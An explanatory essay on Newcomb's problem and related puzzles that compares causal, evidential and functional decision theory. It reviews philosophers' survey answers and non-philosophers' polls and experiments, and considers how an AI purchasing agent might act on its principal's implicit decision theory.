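# What people choose in Newcomb-like problems, and whether an AI agent acting for them can follow it

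## The choice problems and the decision theories they separate

Decision theory is the study of how a person should choose when the outcome is uncertain. The standard method is to multiply the worth of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and take the option with the highest total. This total is called the option's expected utility, or its expected value when worth is measured in money. The method doesn't specify which probabilities to use, and for most choices this doesn't matter. It matters in Newcomb-like problems, where an action is evidence about an outcome that it does not cause, and decision theories that agree nearly everywhere else give different answers about what to do.

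Philosophers have argued over Newcomb-like problems since 1969, and researchers have since put them to other people, in questionnaires and for real money. The answers now also matter for AI agents, programs that make some choices on behalf of a person or group (the agent's *principal*). An agent that faces a Newcomb-like problem has to choose, and presumably it should choose what its principal would want.

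### Newcomb's problem

William Newcomb, a Californian physicist, devised the original problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard about it from a mutual friend at a cocktail party, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and published it in 1969 in "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice". In its usual form, a person is offered a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. The person may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing), and keeps whatever is inside. A predictor with an excellent record has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if the forecast was one-boxing. The person knows all of this, and nobody can now change the contents.

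| | Opaque box holds $1,000,000 | Opaque box is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the two competing arguments in 1974, in a text that Gardner printed in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, his column in Scientific American. The expected-value argument relies on the predictor's record, which implies that someone who takes both boxes will almost certainly find the opaque one empty, and someone who takes only the opaque one will almost certainly find the million. The dominance argument doesn't depend on the record. One option dominates another if it does better whatever the unknown facts are, and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead in each column of the table. Nozick explained that the two-boxer is not trying to outwit the predictor, as many readers had thought, but fully expects to leave with $1,000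 and still thinks that taking both boxes is right.

An obvious way to resist the dominance argument is to relabel the columns "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong". Two-boxing then yields $1,000 in the first column and $1,001,000 in the second, while one-boxing yields $1,000,000 and $0, so neither act is better in both. Dominance reasoning also fails in ordinary cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who does not study because he reasons that the effort is wasted if he is going to pass and wasted if he is going to fail. His mistake is that studying changes the chance of passing. So one might allow dominance reasoning only where the probabilities of the states do not vary with the act, which would rule it out in Newcomb's problem.

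Nozick had considered that rule and rejected it because of the following case. A man does not know which of two men was his father. One of them died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also brings a leaning towards scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he takes up baseball because he reasons that choosing the academic life would be a sign that he has the gene. Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild", because the son's career does not affect who his father was. On this view, what matters is whether the act influences the state, not just whether it changes one's estimate of the state. Nozick was cautious about how much the example proves, writing that anyone who argues from a clear case to a disputed one must also explain why the disputed case is less clear.

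### Three decision theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by how good the outcomes are that one should expect on learning that one did it. Its calculation uses conditional probabilities:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

Here *a* is the act, *s* ranges over the possible states of the world, u(a, s) is the worth of doing *a* in state *s*, and P(s | a) is the probability of *s* given *a*. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxing has a value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and two-boxing has a value of 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so an EDT agent takes one box.

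Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it causes. There are several formulations, and David Lewis's is the simplest to write down:

U(a) = Σ P(k) × u(a, k)

Each *k* is a full hypothesis about whether and how the things the person cares about depend causally on the present act. The probability of *k* is not conditional on *a*, which is the only difference from EDT. Let *q* be the person's probability that the million is already in the box. One-boxing is then worth q × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *q*, including the very low value that a convinced two-boxer ought to hold.

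Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, restates the contrast in terms familiar from medical statistics. EDT compares the average utility of people who in fact do *a* with that of people who do something else. CDT compares the averages that would result if an outside intervention made everyone do *a* or made everyone do something else. The two comparisons can give different answers when smokers and non-smokers already differ in their genes.

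Functional decision theory (FDT) is much younger. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, hold that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever that procedure is run or predicted. They treat all three theories as versions of a single formula that differ in how they read the words "if I do *a*". Under FDT it becomes, roughly:

F(a) = Σ P(outcome o, if this procedure outputs a) × u(o)

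Their analogy is a pair of working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but anyone who imagines one giving a different answer to 6288 + 1048 would imagine the other's answer changing too. An accurate predictor's model of a person's reasoning is something like a second calculator, so when an FDT agent imagines two-boxing, she also imagines the prediction changing. In Newcomb's problem, she calculates an expected payoff of $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, the same as under EDT.

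The two theories part in the smoking lesion problem, which has the same shape as Nozick's story about the father. In this imaginary world smoking does not cause cancer. A lesion causes both a love of smoking and, 99% of the time, a fatal cancer; people without the lesion get the cancer 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and escaping the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An EDT agent refrains, because smoking would be terrible news. A CDT agent smokes. So does an FDT agent, since the lesion does not model anyone's reasoning and her decision procedure could output "smoke" or "refrain" without the lesion being any different. (Some philosophers have built refined versions of EDT on which the agent smokes, but on those versions she also takes both of Newcomb's boxes.)

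Yudkowsky and Soares say the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT is that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason from a logical impossibility. FDT requires such reasoning because an agent using it must consider what would follow if a fixed procedure with a fixed input had a different output, when only one output is possible. They add that people seem to manage this tolerably well when they think about how others will predict them.

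### How accurate the predictor must be

The conflict between CDT and EDT does not need a nearly infallible predictor. Write M for the prize in the opaque box, T for the sure sum in the transparent one, and *p* for the predictor's accuracy. Under EDT one-boxing is worth pM. Two-boxing is worth (1 − p)(M + T) + pT, which simplifies to (1 − p)M + T. One-boxing is better when

pM > (1 − p)M + T, that is, when p > (M + T) / (2M).

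With the usual sums, the threshold accuracy is 1,001,000 / 2,000,000 = 0.5005, where both options have an expected value of $500,500. Many of the readers who wrote to Scientific American calculated the same figure and, as Nozick remarked, saw no problem.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, gives an equivalent formula for the threshold, (1 + r)/2, where *r* is the value of the thousand divided by the value of the million. His version also covers a predictor who is better at spotting one kind of person than the other, since only the average of the two accuracies counts. The political scientist William Riker, one of Gardner's correspondents, suggested that one-boxers and two-boxers merely differ in how much they value additional money. Most people do value an extra million at less than a thousand times an extra thousand, which raises *r* and with it the threshold. But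 against a 99% predictor, EDT favours two boxes only if *r* is above 0.98, so the thousand would have to be worth nearly as much as the million. Few people's tastes in money can explain two-boxing in that case. Riker's suggestion is more plausible when the prize is smaller relative to the sure sum. If the prize is only ten times the sure sum, the predictor must be 55% accurate before EDT favours one box.

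This low bar makes the problem more realistic than it sounds. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that a predictor could be accurate enough to make the two theories disagree using only today's technology and ordinary statistical patterns in facts such as a participant's age or school grades. He also spells out conditions that short statements of the problem leave implicit. The participant must have time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, and must care only about the money from this one occasion, not about how a future predictor will see him. Nothing he knows about himself, including how his deliberation is going, should lead him to think that the predictor is more or less accurate in his own case. This last condition matters for experiments, because a participant who thinks he is unusually hard to predict is in effect facing a different problem.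 Neal recommends taking both boxes in these realistic versions.

### News value and causal effect

EDT and CDT disagree about whether an act's news value, which is how good it would be to learn that one had done it, should guide choice. In 1978, Allan Gibbard and William Harper distinguished an act's news value from its efficacy in bringing about what one wants. James Joyce, defending CDT in a 1999 book, called the two quantities auspiciousness and efficacy.

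*The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* illustrates the difference with a thought experiment in which you wake up after a Newcomb choice with no memory of what you chose. Even a committed two-boxer may hope to hear that she took one box, because that would mean she is almost certainly rich. Joyce accepts this and thinks it explains why people feel torn, with "auspiciousness pulling one way and efficacy pulling the other", but he holds that efficacy must win when the issue is what to do. Richard Jeffrey, whose 1965 book gave EDT its formula, wrote that for someone still deliberating, preferring an act as news and preferring it as an act come to the same thing, "for he makes the news". Causal theorists reply that this amounts to what Gallow calls "managing the news", which means picking an act because it is a welcome sign, even where another act would leave the world better.

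One-boxers argue that they nearly always leave with a million dollars, while two-boxers nearly always leave with a thousand. This is known as the "why ain'cha rich?" argument. Two-boxers answer, as Spencer explains in his review of the collection *Newcomb's Problem*, that the comparison should be between people who had the same opportunities. Among people who faced a full box, those who took both boxes left $1,000 richer than those who took one, and the same is true among people who faced an empty box. Arif Ahmed, who edited the collection, responds that an agent's opportunities should be whatever her own choice gives her evidence about. By that standard, everyone facing the predictor is in the same position, and one-boxers do better. Spencer is unconvinced, because one could then improve a person's opportunities just by deluding her.

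### Two more problems, and where each theory comes down

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two separated players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both cooperated. Lewis gave the game Newcomb's payoffs. Each player may take a thousand dollars or leave it, and each receives a million if and only if the *other* player leaves the thousand. Taking the money is defecting, and leaving it is cooperating. The other player takes the place of the predictor, because a good way to predict a person is to watch a replica of her in the same predicament, and Lewis pointed out that the most readily available replica is another human being. An EDT agent cooperates if she thinks the probability that the two choices will match is above a threshold. With these payoffs the threshold is again 0.5005, so the replica need not be a good one, though other payoffs can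 push the threshold much higher. Lewis himself would defect however alike the players were, for the same reason that he would take both boxes. An FDT agent cooperates only if the other player's choice depends on the same decision procedure, so resemblance alone is not enough. Yudkowsky and Soares use the clear case of a psychological twin who reasons in exactly the same way, and there an FDT agent cooperates.

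In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, the agent chooses after already benefiting from the prediction. A man is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take him to the city if he will give her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot enforce this, but she can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Being left behind would cost him the equivalent of $1,000,000. Once he has reached the city, paying would only cause him a loss, so a CDT agent does not pay. An EDT agent does not pay either, because she already knows that she is safe, and paying would only be evidence that she is $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this about themselves, neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave them in the desert. An FDT agent looks for the output of her decision procedure that does best given that the driver is in effect reading it.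 If the driver is equally good at recognising honest and dishonest promises, a procedure that pays has an expected loss of $10,990 and one that does not has an expected loss of $990,000, so the FDT agent pays.

Yudkowsky and Soares observe that many people intuitively think paying is rational. They also note that the problem has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent and the person can see the million, yet the common view there is that one should take both boxes. They suspect that people judge the two problems differently because dying in the desert is vivid, or because cheating a rescuer has moral overtones. Either would also give a person reasons to pay that have nothing to do with FDT.

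| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, 99% accurate predictor | Take both boxes | Take the opaque box only | Take the opaque box only |
| Prisoner's dilemma against a psychological twin | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Smoking lesion | Smoke | Refrain | Smoke |
| Parfit's hitchhiker, once in the city | Do not pay | Do not pay | Pay |

### Implicit decision theories, and an agent that has to choose

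Few people have a stated view on these theories, but they may still choose as though they had one. A person's *implicit decision theory* is the unstated rule, if there is one, that her choices fit. Identifying it takes more than one problem, because Newcomb's problem alone does not separate EDT from FDT, and the hitchhiker alone does not separate EDT from CDT. In the table, someone who one-boxes, smokes and pays matches the FDT column throughout, while someone who one-boxes, refrains and pays matches no column. Even a perfect match would not be conclusive, because people also one-box for reasons that belong to none of the three theories, such as a suspicion that their choice somehow affects the earlier prediction.

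Suppose a small firm has an AI agent buy its packaging. The seller gives a $100 handling credit to any buyer who claims it. Before the deal, the seller's software forecasts whether this buyer will claim the credit, and the seller writes a $10,000 rebate into the contract only if the forecast is "no claim". The buyer can't see whether the rebate is there until after the sale. The agent knows how the scheme works, and the firm will never deal with this seller again. This is a version of Newcomb's problem in which EDT favors forgoing the credit if the software's accuracy is above 0.505. If the software is right 80% of the time, under EDT forgoing the credit is worth $8,000 and claiming it is worth $2,100. Under CDT the agent should claim the credit, because claiming it can't change whether the rebate is in the contract. Under FDT the agent should forgo the credit if the software models how the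 agent reaches decisions, but claim it if the software relies on some incidental feature of the firm, such as its postcode.

The agent must either claim the credit or not, and if its developers never considered the matter, their training has determined its choice by accident. It could refer the question to the firm's owner, but the owner would then face the same problem, probably with less time to think about it.

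Lewis listed "a pattern of bits in a computer" among the things that could serve as a person's replica, and a seller with access to the same model could run a copy of the buying agent to see what it does. Neal argues that when a predictor works by simulating someone's thoughts, the person choosing cannot tell whether he is the original or the simulation. Since a simulated choice does cause the box to be filled or left empty, even CDT then favours taking one box. His argument concerns human participants and depends on a contested view of consciousness, but a purchasing agent that cannot distinguish a trial run from a real order is in a similar position. CDT, too, could then favour forgoing the credit. The agent cannot decide between claiming and forgoing the credit just by knowing that the firm wants to spend less on packaging, because both are ways of trying to spend less.

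## How philosophers answer Newcomb's problem

David Bourget and David Chalmers surveyed philosophers in 2009 and 2020 through PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing, and asked about Newcomb's problem both times. In each survey, more philosophers favoured taking two boxes than one, and specialists in decision theory favoured two boxes by a much wider margin. A large share of respondents took neither side.

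### The 2009 survey

For the first survey, described in *What do philosophers believe?*, Bourget and Chalmers (2014) invited all 1,972 regular faculty members in 99 leading departments, and 931 of them (47%) completed it online in November 2009. Sixty-two of the departments were in the United States and 18 in Britain. Bourget and Chalmers acknowledge that this group leans strongly towards analytic philosophy, so the results are a poor guide to what philosophers in other traditions think.

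The question was "Newcomb's problem: one box or two boxes?", without the sums of money or the predictor's record. Respondents could accept either answer or lean towards it. They could also accept both, reject both, take an intermediate or alternative view, call the question too unclear, deny that there is a fact of the matter, or say that they were undecided or not familiar enough with the issue. They could also skip the question.

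In *On the Conception and Design of the PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers explain that they kept the labels short because any longer explanation "would inevitably be tendentious". The drawback was that Newcomb's problem and a question about the nature of time drew the highest share of "insufficiently familiar" answers.

According to PhilPapers' *Preliminary Survey results*, 292 of the 931 respondents (31.4%) accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, and 198 (21.3%) towards taking one. The remaining 441 (47.4%) gave other responses. This group includes people who didn't know the problem well, so its size is a poor measure of how many philosophers had thought it over and remained undecided. Among the 490 who took a side, 60% were two-boxers.

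### The 2020 survey, and why the raw figures cannot be compared

*The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, by Bourget and Chalmers, describes the second survey, which had 1,785 respondents and 100 questions. Newcomb's problem was one of the 40 questions put to everyone, and its wording was unchanged. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* show 39.0% for two boxes, 31.2% for one and 30.8% for "other".

Most of the apparent growth since 2009, ten points for one-boxing and nearly eight for two-boxing, comes from a change in counting. The 2020 percentages are shares of 1,071 people, because PhilPapers left out the 714 who skipped the question or said they were insufficiently familiar with it. The 2009 survey counted such people as "other". Including the 714 gives about 23% for two boxes, 19% for one, and 58% with no side, which makes both camps appear smaller than in 2009.

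That comparison isn't sound either, because Bourget and Chalmers also changed whom they asked. In six English-speaking countries they now included any department that grants bachelor's degrees and has at least four members, and elsewhere they included philosophers who publish in English. Many people in this wider group may never have had a reason to learn about Newcomb's problem. Respondents in 2020 could also endorse several answers, but this matters little here, since counting only people who endorsed a single answer lowers two-boxing to 38.5% and one-boxing to 30.7%.

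An AI agent acting for a philosopher picked at random from the 2020 respondents would probably find no stated preference between one box and two, because 58% of them stated none.

Counting only people who took a side makes the comparison between the two years fairer, because it removes the problem of how to count the rest. Of those people, 56% were two-boxers in 2020, against 60% in 2009. Some of the remaining gap reflects the wider population surveyed in 2020. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, gives separate figures for departments comparable to those of 2009. Among 470 philosophers there, 43% chose two boxes and 28% chose one, so 61% of those who took a side were two-boxers. Sampling error could move the 61% by about five points either way. These figures show no sign that opinion in these departments changed in eleven years.

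To track change, PhilPapers counts only single answers and compares similar departments, the same departments, or the same people at both dates.

| Group | Respondents | Two boxes | One box | Two-boxers among those who took a side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty, 2009 | 931 | 31.4% | 21.3% | 60% |
| Philosophers, 2020 | 1,071 | 39.0% | 31.2% | 56% |
| Philosophers in 2009-comparable departments, 2020 | 470 | 43% | 28% | 61% |
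| Decision theorists, 2009 | 31 | 61.3% | 25.8% | 70% |
| Decision theorists, 2020 | 48 | 73% | 21% | 78% |
| Decision theorists in 2009-comparable departments, 2020 | 22 | 73% | 23% | 76% |
| Undergraduates, 2009 | 217 | 16.1% | 18.4% | 47% |

(The 2009 rows include people who skipped the question or did not know the problem. The 2020 rows leave them out.)

### Specialists, students and other views

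Respondents named their own specialisations, so a "decision theorist" here is anyone who selected decision theory. Of the 48 decision theorists who answered in 2020, 73% favoured two boxes and 21% favoured one. Because the group is so small, the 95% confidence interval for the two-box share, the range of true shares reasonably consistent with the sample, is wide, from 59% to 83%. Even the low end is far above the 39% for philosophers as a whole. The interval assumes that the 48 are a random sample of decision theorists, but they chose to reply.

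Specialists also favoured two boxes in 2009, when 19 of 31 chose two, 8 chose one and only 4 fell in the "other" category. The LessWrong post suggests that the field has since moved further towards two boxes, though it notes that the numbers are small. In comparable departments the share went from 19 of 31 to 16 of 22, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

No other field favors two boxes nearly as strongly as decision theory does. In the comparable departments, epistemologists favored two boxes by 47% to 32%, metaphysicians by 44% to 32%, and normative ethicists by 42% to 32%. One-boxers outnumbered two-boxers only in ancient Greek and Roman philosophy, by two people, and in aesthetics, by one.

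Bourget and Chalmers also opened the 2009 survey to anyone who wanted to take it. *Why do theists, undergrads, and Less Wrongers favor one-boxing on Newcomb?*, an earlier LessWrong post, reports that of 217 undergraduates, 40 chose one box, 35 chose two, and 142 gave some other response. Those who chose a box were about evenly split. Graduate students as a group favoured one-boxing, according to a December 2009 post on the survey's PhilPapers forum. Bourget and Chalmers count 829 of them in *On the Results of the PhilPapers Surveys*. These students had mostly seen an announcement on PhilPapers or elsewhere on the web, and students who respond to such an announcement may well know more about the subject than their classmates.

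The answers also correlate with views on quite different subjects. In 2009 two-boxers were more likely than one-boxers to be atheists and to be physicalists about the mind. The correlation with atheism was 0.125 across the 655 people who had answered both questions. It is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but it is very weak. It accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the answers, so knowing whether a philosopher believes in God barely helps to predict how many boxes she would favour.

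### Whether to defer to the specialists

Someone with no view of her own might reasonably adopt the experts' view. Most decision theorists favor taking two boxes, which is evidence for doing so if they understand the problem better than other people do.

A post in the December 2009 discussion on the PhilPapers forum compared specialists with philosophers at large. The largest gap by far was over theism, which is much more popular among philosophers of religion. The next group of gaps included two-boxing among decision theorists. The post suggested three possible causes: specialists may judge better, people who already hold a view may be drawn to the specialty, or an insider literature may corrupt specialists' judgement. It added that most philosophers would probably think each cause operates somewhere but disagree about where.

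Specialists know the arguments well, which supports the explanation that they have better judgement. That explanation also fits the 2009 figures, in which 47% of undergraduates, 60% of faculty and 70% of decision theorists who took a side were two-boxers. But the other two explanations predict the same rise. Most specialists in philosophy of religion are theists, though few atheists would accept that this is because they understand the evidence better. The more natural explanation is that believers are more interested in the subject. Something similar could happen in decision theory if students who find the causal argument compelling enjoy the field and stay, while those who find it absurd leave.

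*Newcomb University*, a satirical dialogue, raises the worry about training. A causal theorist shows a visitor round his campus, where trained experts in avoiding shocks stick their fingers into a special type of electrical outlet and get shocked, while children, animals and freshmen keep their fingers out and are fine. The expert thinks the freshmen are irrational because they have not yet taken his advanced course. The satire is a good argument against causal decision theory only if getting shocked shows that one chose badly. Causal theorists deny this, for the same reasons they give when asked why they aren't rich.

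The same objection applies to the LessWrong post on the 2020 survey. The post's author thinks decision theorists are "astonishingly wrong" and ranks the fields by how well their members would do in Newcomb's problem. That ranking assumes the one-boxers' standard of success, which is what the experts disagree about. Trusting the specialists because they respect dominance would be just as circular.

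Training can also produce one-boxers. On LessWrong, where one-boxers outnumbered two-boxers by about nine to one in a 2012 survey, nearly all the posts on decision theory had argued for one-boxing or assumed it. The post on theists and undergraduates, written by a one-boxer, concedes that opinion there might shift if academic decision theorists argued for two-boxing on the site. It also suggests that graduate students would move towards one-boxing if they read more computer science, particularly work on programs that can inspect each other's code. Both guesses are plausible, but nobody seems to have tested either.

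A direct test would ask students for their answer before and after a course in decision theory, and also ask students who never took it. Some of the same people were surveyed by PhilPapers in both 2009 and 2020, but they were already faculty in 2009, after most of the selection and training had happened.

Bourget and Chalmers do not treat the results as evidence about who is right. They mention the comparison with evolution and climate change, where expert agreement counts for a lot, and reply that philosophy arguably shows less convergence over time than science. A bad climate theory will also eventually make a bad prediction, whereas one-boxers and two-boxers predict the same payoffs and disagree about which comparison of payoffs matters, so no result can show that either side is wrong. The specialists' majority view probably deserves some weight because specialists have worked through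 the objections, but it seems unlikely to deserve much, since about a fifth of them have done the same and take one box.

### Endorsing an answer and acting on it

Respondents to both surveys reported which answer they accept or lean towards, but did not face the choice themselves. A philosopher can accept that two-boxing is rational without being sure that she would take both boxes with a million dollars at stake.

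The wording of the 2020 PhilPapers survey doesn't settle whether respondents were reporting what one ought to choose in Newcomb's problem or what they would choose themselves. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* lists the trolley problem with the words "what ought one do?" and the experience machine (a device that would give its user a lifetime of pleasant illusions) with "would you enter?", but it lists Newcomb's problem with neither. Some respondents may have answered the first question and others the second.

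Wording affected answers to the trolley problem. Bourget and Chalmers first offered only "straight or turn", and many of their testers complained that this was too ambiguous. The proportions giving each answer shifted when they asked explicitly what was permissible. Another philosopher, who had surveyed the profession with Fiery Cushman using a full description of the case, wrote on the PhilPapers forum that their results did not match the 2009 survey's very well. There is no similar check for Newcomb's problem.

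A sincere two-boxer might also have a reason to take one box. The post on theists and undergraduates points out that the stakes are very unequal for a person unsure which decision theory is correct. Against a 99% accurate predictor, two-boxing is better by $1,000 if CDT is right, and one-boxing is better by $979,000 if EDT is right. Someone who weights these sums by her confidence in each theory should take one box if she gives EDT more than about a one in a thousand chance of being right. By this reasoning, a philosopher who is 95% sure of CDT would tick "two boxes" in the survey but take only the opaque box. Not everyone accepts the reasoning, because it assumes that a dollar of value according to CDT can be traded against a dollar according to EDT. It also doesn't seem to explain the one-boxers on LessWrong, most of whom said in a poll that they were at least 99% confident. But the policy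 is coherent, and a survey of endorsements can't distinguish a two-boxer who follows it from one who would take both boxes.

The difference would matter to the packaging firm's buying agent. Suppose the firm's owner is a philosopher who answered "two boxes" in 2020. An agent that took that answer as an instruction would claim the $100 credit. But if the owner hedges between theories and the seller's software is right 80% of the time, she would want the agent to forgo the credit if her confidence in EDT was above about 2%.

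## How non-philosophers answer Newcomb's problem in polls and questionnaires

Most non-philosophers who answer Newcomb's problem say they would take only one box. The majority ranges from just over half in a large newspaper poll to about nine in ten in a small early study. In one recent experiment, however, two-thirds of the participants took both boxes. The same researchers had given a nearly identical questionnaire to another group of Americans, and 85% of that group took one box.

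### Polls of readers and viewers

Nozick was the first to informally ask people for their answers to the problem. In his 1969 paper, as quoted by Spencer, he wrote that almost all the friends and students he asked found the answer obvious, but they seemed to "divide almost evenly" over what it was, and each half thought the other was being silly.

Gardner's readers leaned further towards one box. His first column on the problem, in July 1973, brought in a flood of letters, and Nozick looked them over for the follow-up. Of the first 148 readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both, so 71% of those who chose were one-boxers. The other 22 declined the choice. Thirteen thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four held that no such predictor could exist, and five recommended some form of cheating. (One of the five imagined a numerologist walking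 in with a scanner and leaving with whichever boxes held money.)

In *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, Preston Greene and colleagues give a larger count, presumably from a later tally of the same mail. Of 652 replies, 483 (74%) were for one box. Greene and colleagues point out that Gardner's article had set out the case for each side, so the replies partly reflect which argument readers found more persuasive.

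The letters are more informative than a bare count because the writers gave reasons. Several said their choice would depend on when the predictor made its forecast. If it came after they had started thinking about the problem, they would try hard to settle on one box so that the predictor would detect this, and some hoped to change their minds at the last minute. If it came before they had considered the problem, they would take both. These readers were reasoning causally in both cases, since they leaned towards one box only when their thoughts could still influence the forecast.

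Two of the one-boxers, Robert Heppe and A. S. Gilbert, argued that, in effect, the human moves first and the predictor then finds out or guesses the move. If the predictor really did learn the human's choice before filling the box, CDT would also recommend taking one box. Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer, would take both boxes "without hesitation", expecting the second to be empty, because he wanted to show that he was willing to gamble on his own free will. CDT also recommends taking both boxes, but Asimov chose them because he valued the gesture more than the million dollars.

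Newer polls are much bigger but don't record respondents' reasons. *The obvious problem that no one can agree on*, a 2026 video by Yost and Mebius for the YouTube science channel Veritasium, cites a 2016 Guardian poll of over 31,000 people, in which 53.5% chose one box and 46.5% chose both. In Veritasium's own poll of its audience, two-thirds of the more than 24,000 responses were for one box.

The two polls differ by 13 points, but with samples this large, random error is only about half a percentage point either way. The difference has to come from something else, such as who chose to answer or how each poll worded the question. The video gives the result of the channel's poll but not the wording of its question. Neither poll drew a random sample, and collecting more answers from the same kind of volunteer would not correct for that.

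One of the video's presenters, a self-described fervent two-boxer, says he would take one box if his choice could change the past, if the game had many rounds and he could build a reputation, or if he could give the computer his word before it made its prediction. In each case he would have an ordinary causal reason to take one box, or at least to commit to it. Someone who answers a quick online poll with one of these situations vaguely in mind will show up as a one-boxer, even if she would take both boxes in the problem as philosophers understand it.

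The decision theorists Caspar Oesterheld and Johannes Treutlein gathered all the polls they could find. People outside professional philosophy tended to choose one box, and the largest polls came closest to an even split. The Guardian's figures fit that pattern, but Veritasium's don't. The annual LessWrong surveys were among the most lopsided.

### The first controlled studies

Kenneth MacCrimmon and Stig Larsson ran the first controlled study in 1979. Of their 19 participants, 17 took one box. Greene and colleagues, who review the earlier research, think these participants may have believed that their choice could affect the prediction after it was made. The sample is also so small that the 95% confidence interval for the one-box share runs from about 69% to 97%, so the study shows a clear majority but gives only a rough estimate of its size.

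In 1992, Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tried to remove the suggestion that participants' choices could affect the past. They replaced the mysterious predictor with a fictitious computer program that predicted choices from an existing database. Even so, 26 of the 40 participants (65%) took one box and 14 took both.

Shafir and Tversky held that without backward causation there are no grounds for taking one box, so they needed another explanation for the 26 participants (65%) who did. They proposed *quasi-magical thinking*, which means acting as if one's choice influenced a settled fact without believing that it does. A football fan does roughly this when he puts on his lucky shirt to watch a match on television, though he would laugh at the idea that the shirt affects the players. Shafir and Tversky concluded that the 26 were thinking this way about the boxes.

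That conclusion follows only if nobody could have had another reason to take one box. EDT and FDT can both favour one box, and participants may have reasoned roughly along either line without any quasi-magical thinking. It seems safer to treat 65% as an upper limit on quasi-magical thinking in this sample than as a measurement of it.

The 40 participants may not all have been facing Newcomb's problem. Neal requires that participants not think themselves unusually hard to predict, which is difficult to ensure with a questionnaire. Someone who doubts that a program could predict his choices from a database may think its accuracy is close to 50%, and then EDT and CDT both recommend taking both boxes. Some of the 14 two-boxers may have had this doubt. Some one-boxers may have thought the program was somehow following their reasoning as they went along, which would give them a causal reason to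 take one box. The first misreading would increase two-boxing and the second would increase one-boxing, but the totals can't be used to tell how common either was.

### Two experiments with opposite results

Preston Greene, Andrew Latham, Kristie Miller and Michael Nielsen wanted larger samples, a problem statement without arguments for either side, and a check that participants had understood it. Their 2024 article, *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers*, contains two experiments.

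Participants in both experiments imagined that they were on a game show. The host offers them $1,000, which they can take or refuse. Before the show, a machine predicted which they would do, and if it predicted a refusal, $1 million went into their bank account. They can't check the account before choosing. The machine has made two million predictions and has never been wrong. Refusing the $1,000 corresponds to one-boxing and taking it to two-boxing. This version without boxes comes from the philosopher J. H. Sobel, who thought the boxes added needless complications, and Joyce adapted it in his 1999 book. The prizes were imaginary, and participants received a flat fee of $1 in the first experiment and $1.50 in the second.

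For their first experiment, Greene and colleagues recruited 343 US residents through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. They kept 99 of them, and 84 of those (84.8%) one-boxed, refusing the thousand. For the second, they recruited 320 US residents through Prolific, a similar website, and kept 92, of whom 31 (33.7%) one-boxed. Chance can't plausibly explain the reversal, since the 95% confidence intervals for one-boxing are roughly 77% to 91% and 25% to 44%, respectively.

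| Poll or study | Respondents who chose | Share taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| Letters to Gardner, first 148, 1973–74 | 126 | 71% |
| MacCrimmon and Larsson, 1979 | 19 | 89.5% |
| Shafir and Tversky, 1992 | 40 | 65% |
| The Guardian, 2016 | over 31,000 | 53.5% |
| Veritasium's audience, 2026 | over 24,000 | about 67% |
| Greene and colleagues, first experiment | 99 | 84.8% |
| Greene and colleagues, second experiment | 92 | 33.7% |

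Both experiments lost about 71% of their participants. Greene and colleagues dropped anyone who failed an attention check, did not follow the instructions, or got even one comprehension question wrong, including questions about a second, unrelated story. Those who remained were probably more careful than most people, so the results describe careful readers better than they describe the public.

The missing answers could have changed the results a lot. If every excluded person had one-boxed, the one-boxing share would have been 96% in the first experiment and 81% in the second, compared with 24% and 10% if none had. Neither extreme is likely, but the reversal has been shown only for the people who were not excluded.

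### Why the majority might have switched

The second experiment differed from the first in three ways. The story added a sentence explaining that the machine collects information about the participant before the show and uses it to make the prediction. Participants answered four comprehension questions about the game instead of two, and they came from Prolific instead of Mechanical Turk.

Greene and colleagues think the questions had the most effect. The first experiment asked two questions about cases where the machine is right: what a participant would receive after refusing the thousand if the machine had predicted a refusal, and after taking it if the machine had predicted that. The second experiment added questions about cases where the machine is wrong. Greene and colleagues think answering the questions makes participants notice that the million is either in the account or not, whatever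 they now do. They think the added sentence had less effect, because Shafir and Tversky had explained their program in a very similar way and still found a majority for one box. That comparison is rather weak evidence, since Shafir and Tversky's study had 40 participants, took place three decades earlier, and used a different story.

This explanation rests on Greene and colleagues' suspicion that people take one box because they follow an unspoken rule of thumb, which is to treat two things as causally connected when they are almost perfectly correlated. This is close to quasi-magical thinking, because here too people may act as if their choice had an effect without believing that it does. But the rule of thumb explains more, because it implies that one-boxing should become less common when something weakens the impression of a perfect correlation, as picturing a case in which the machine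 gets it wrong could do.

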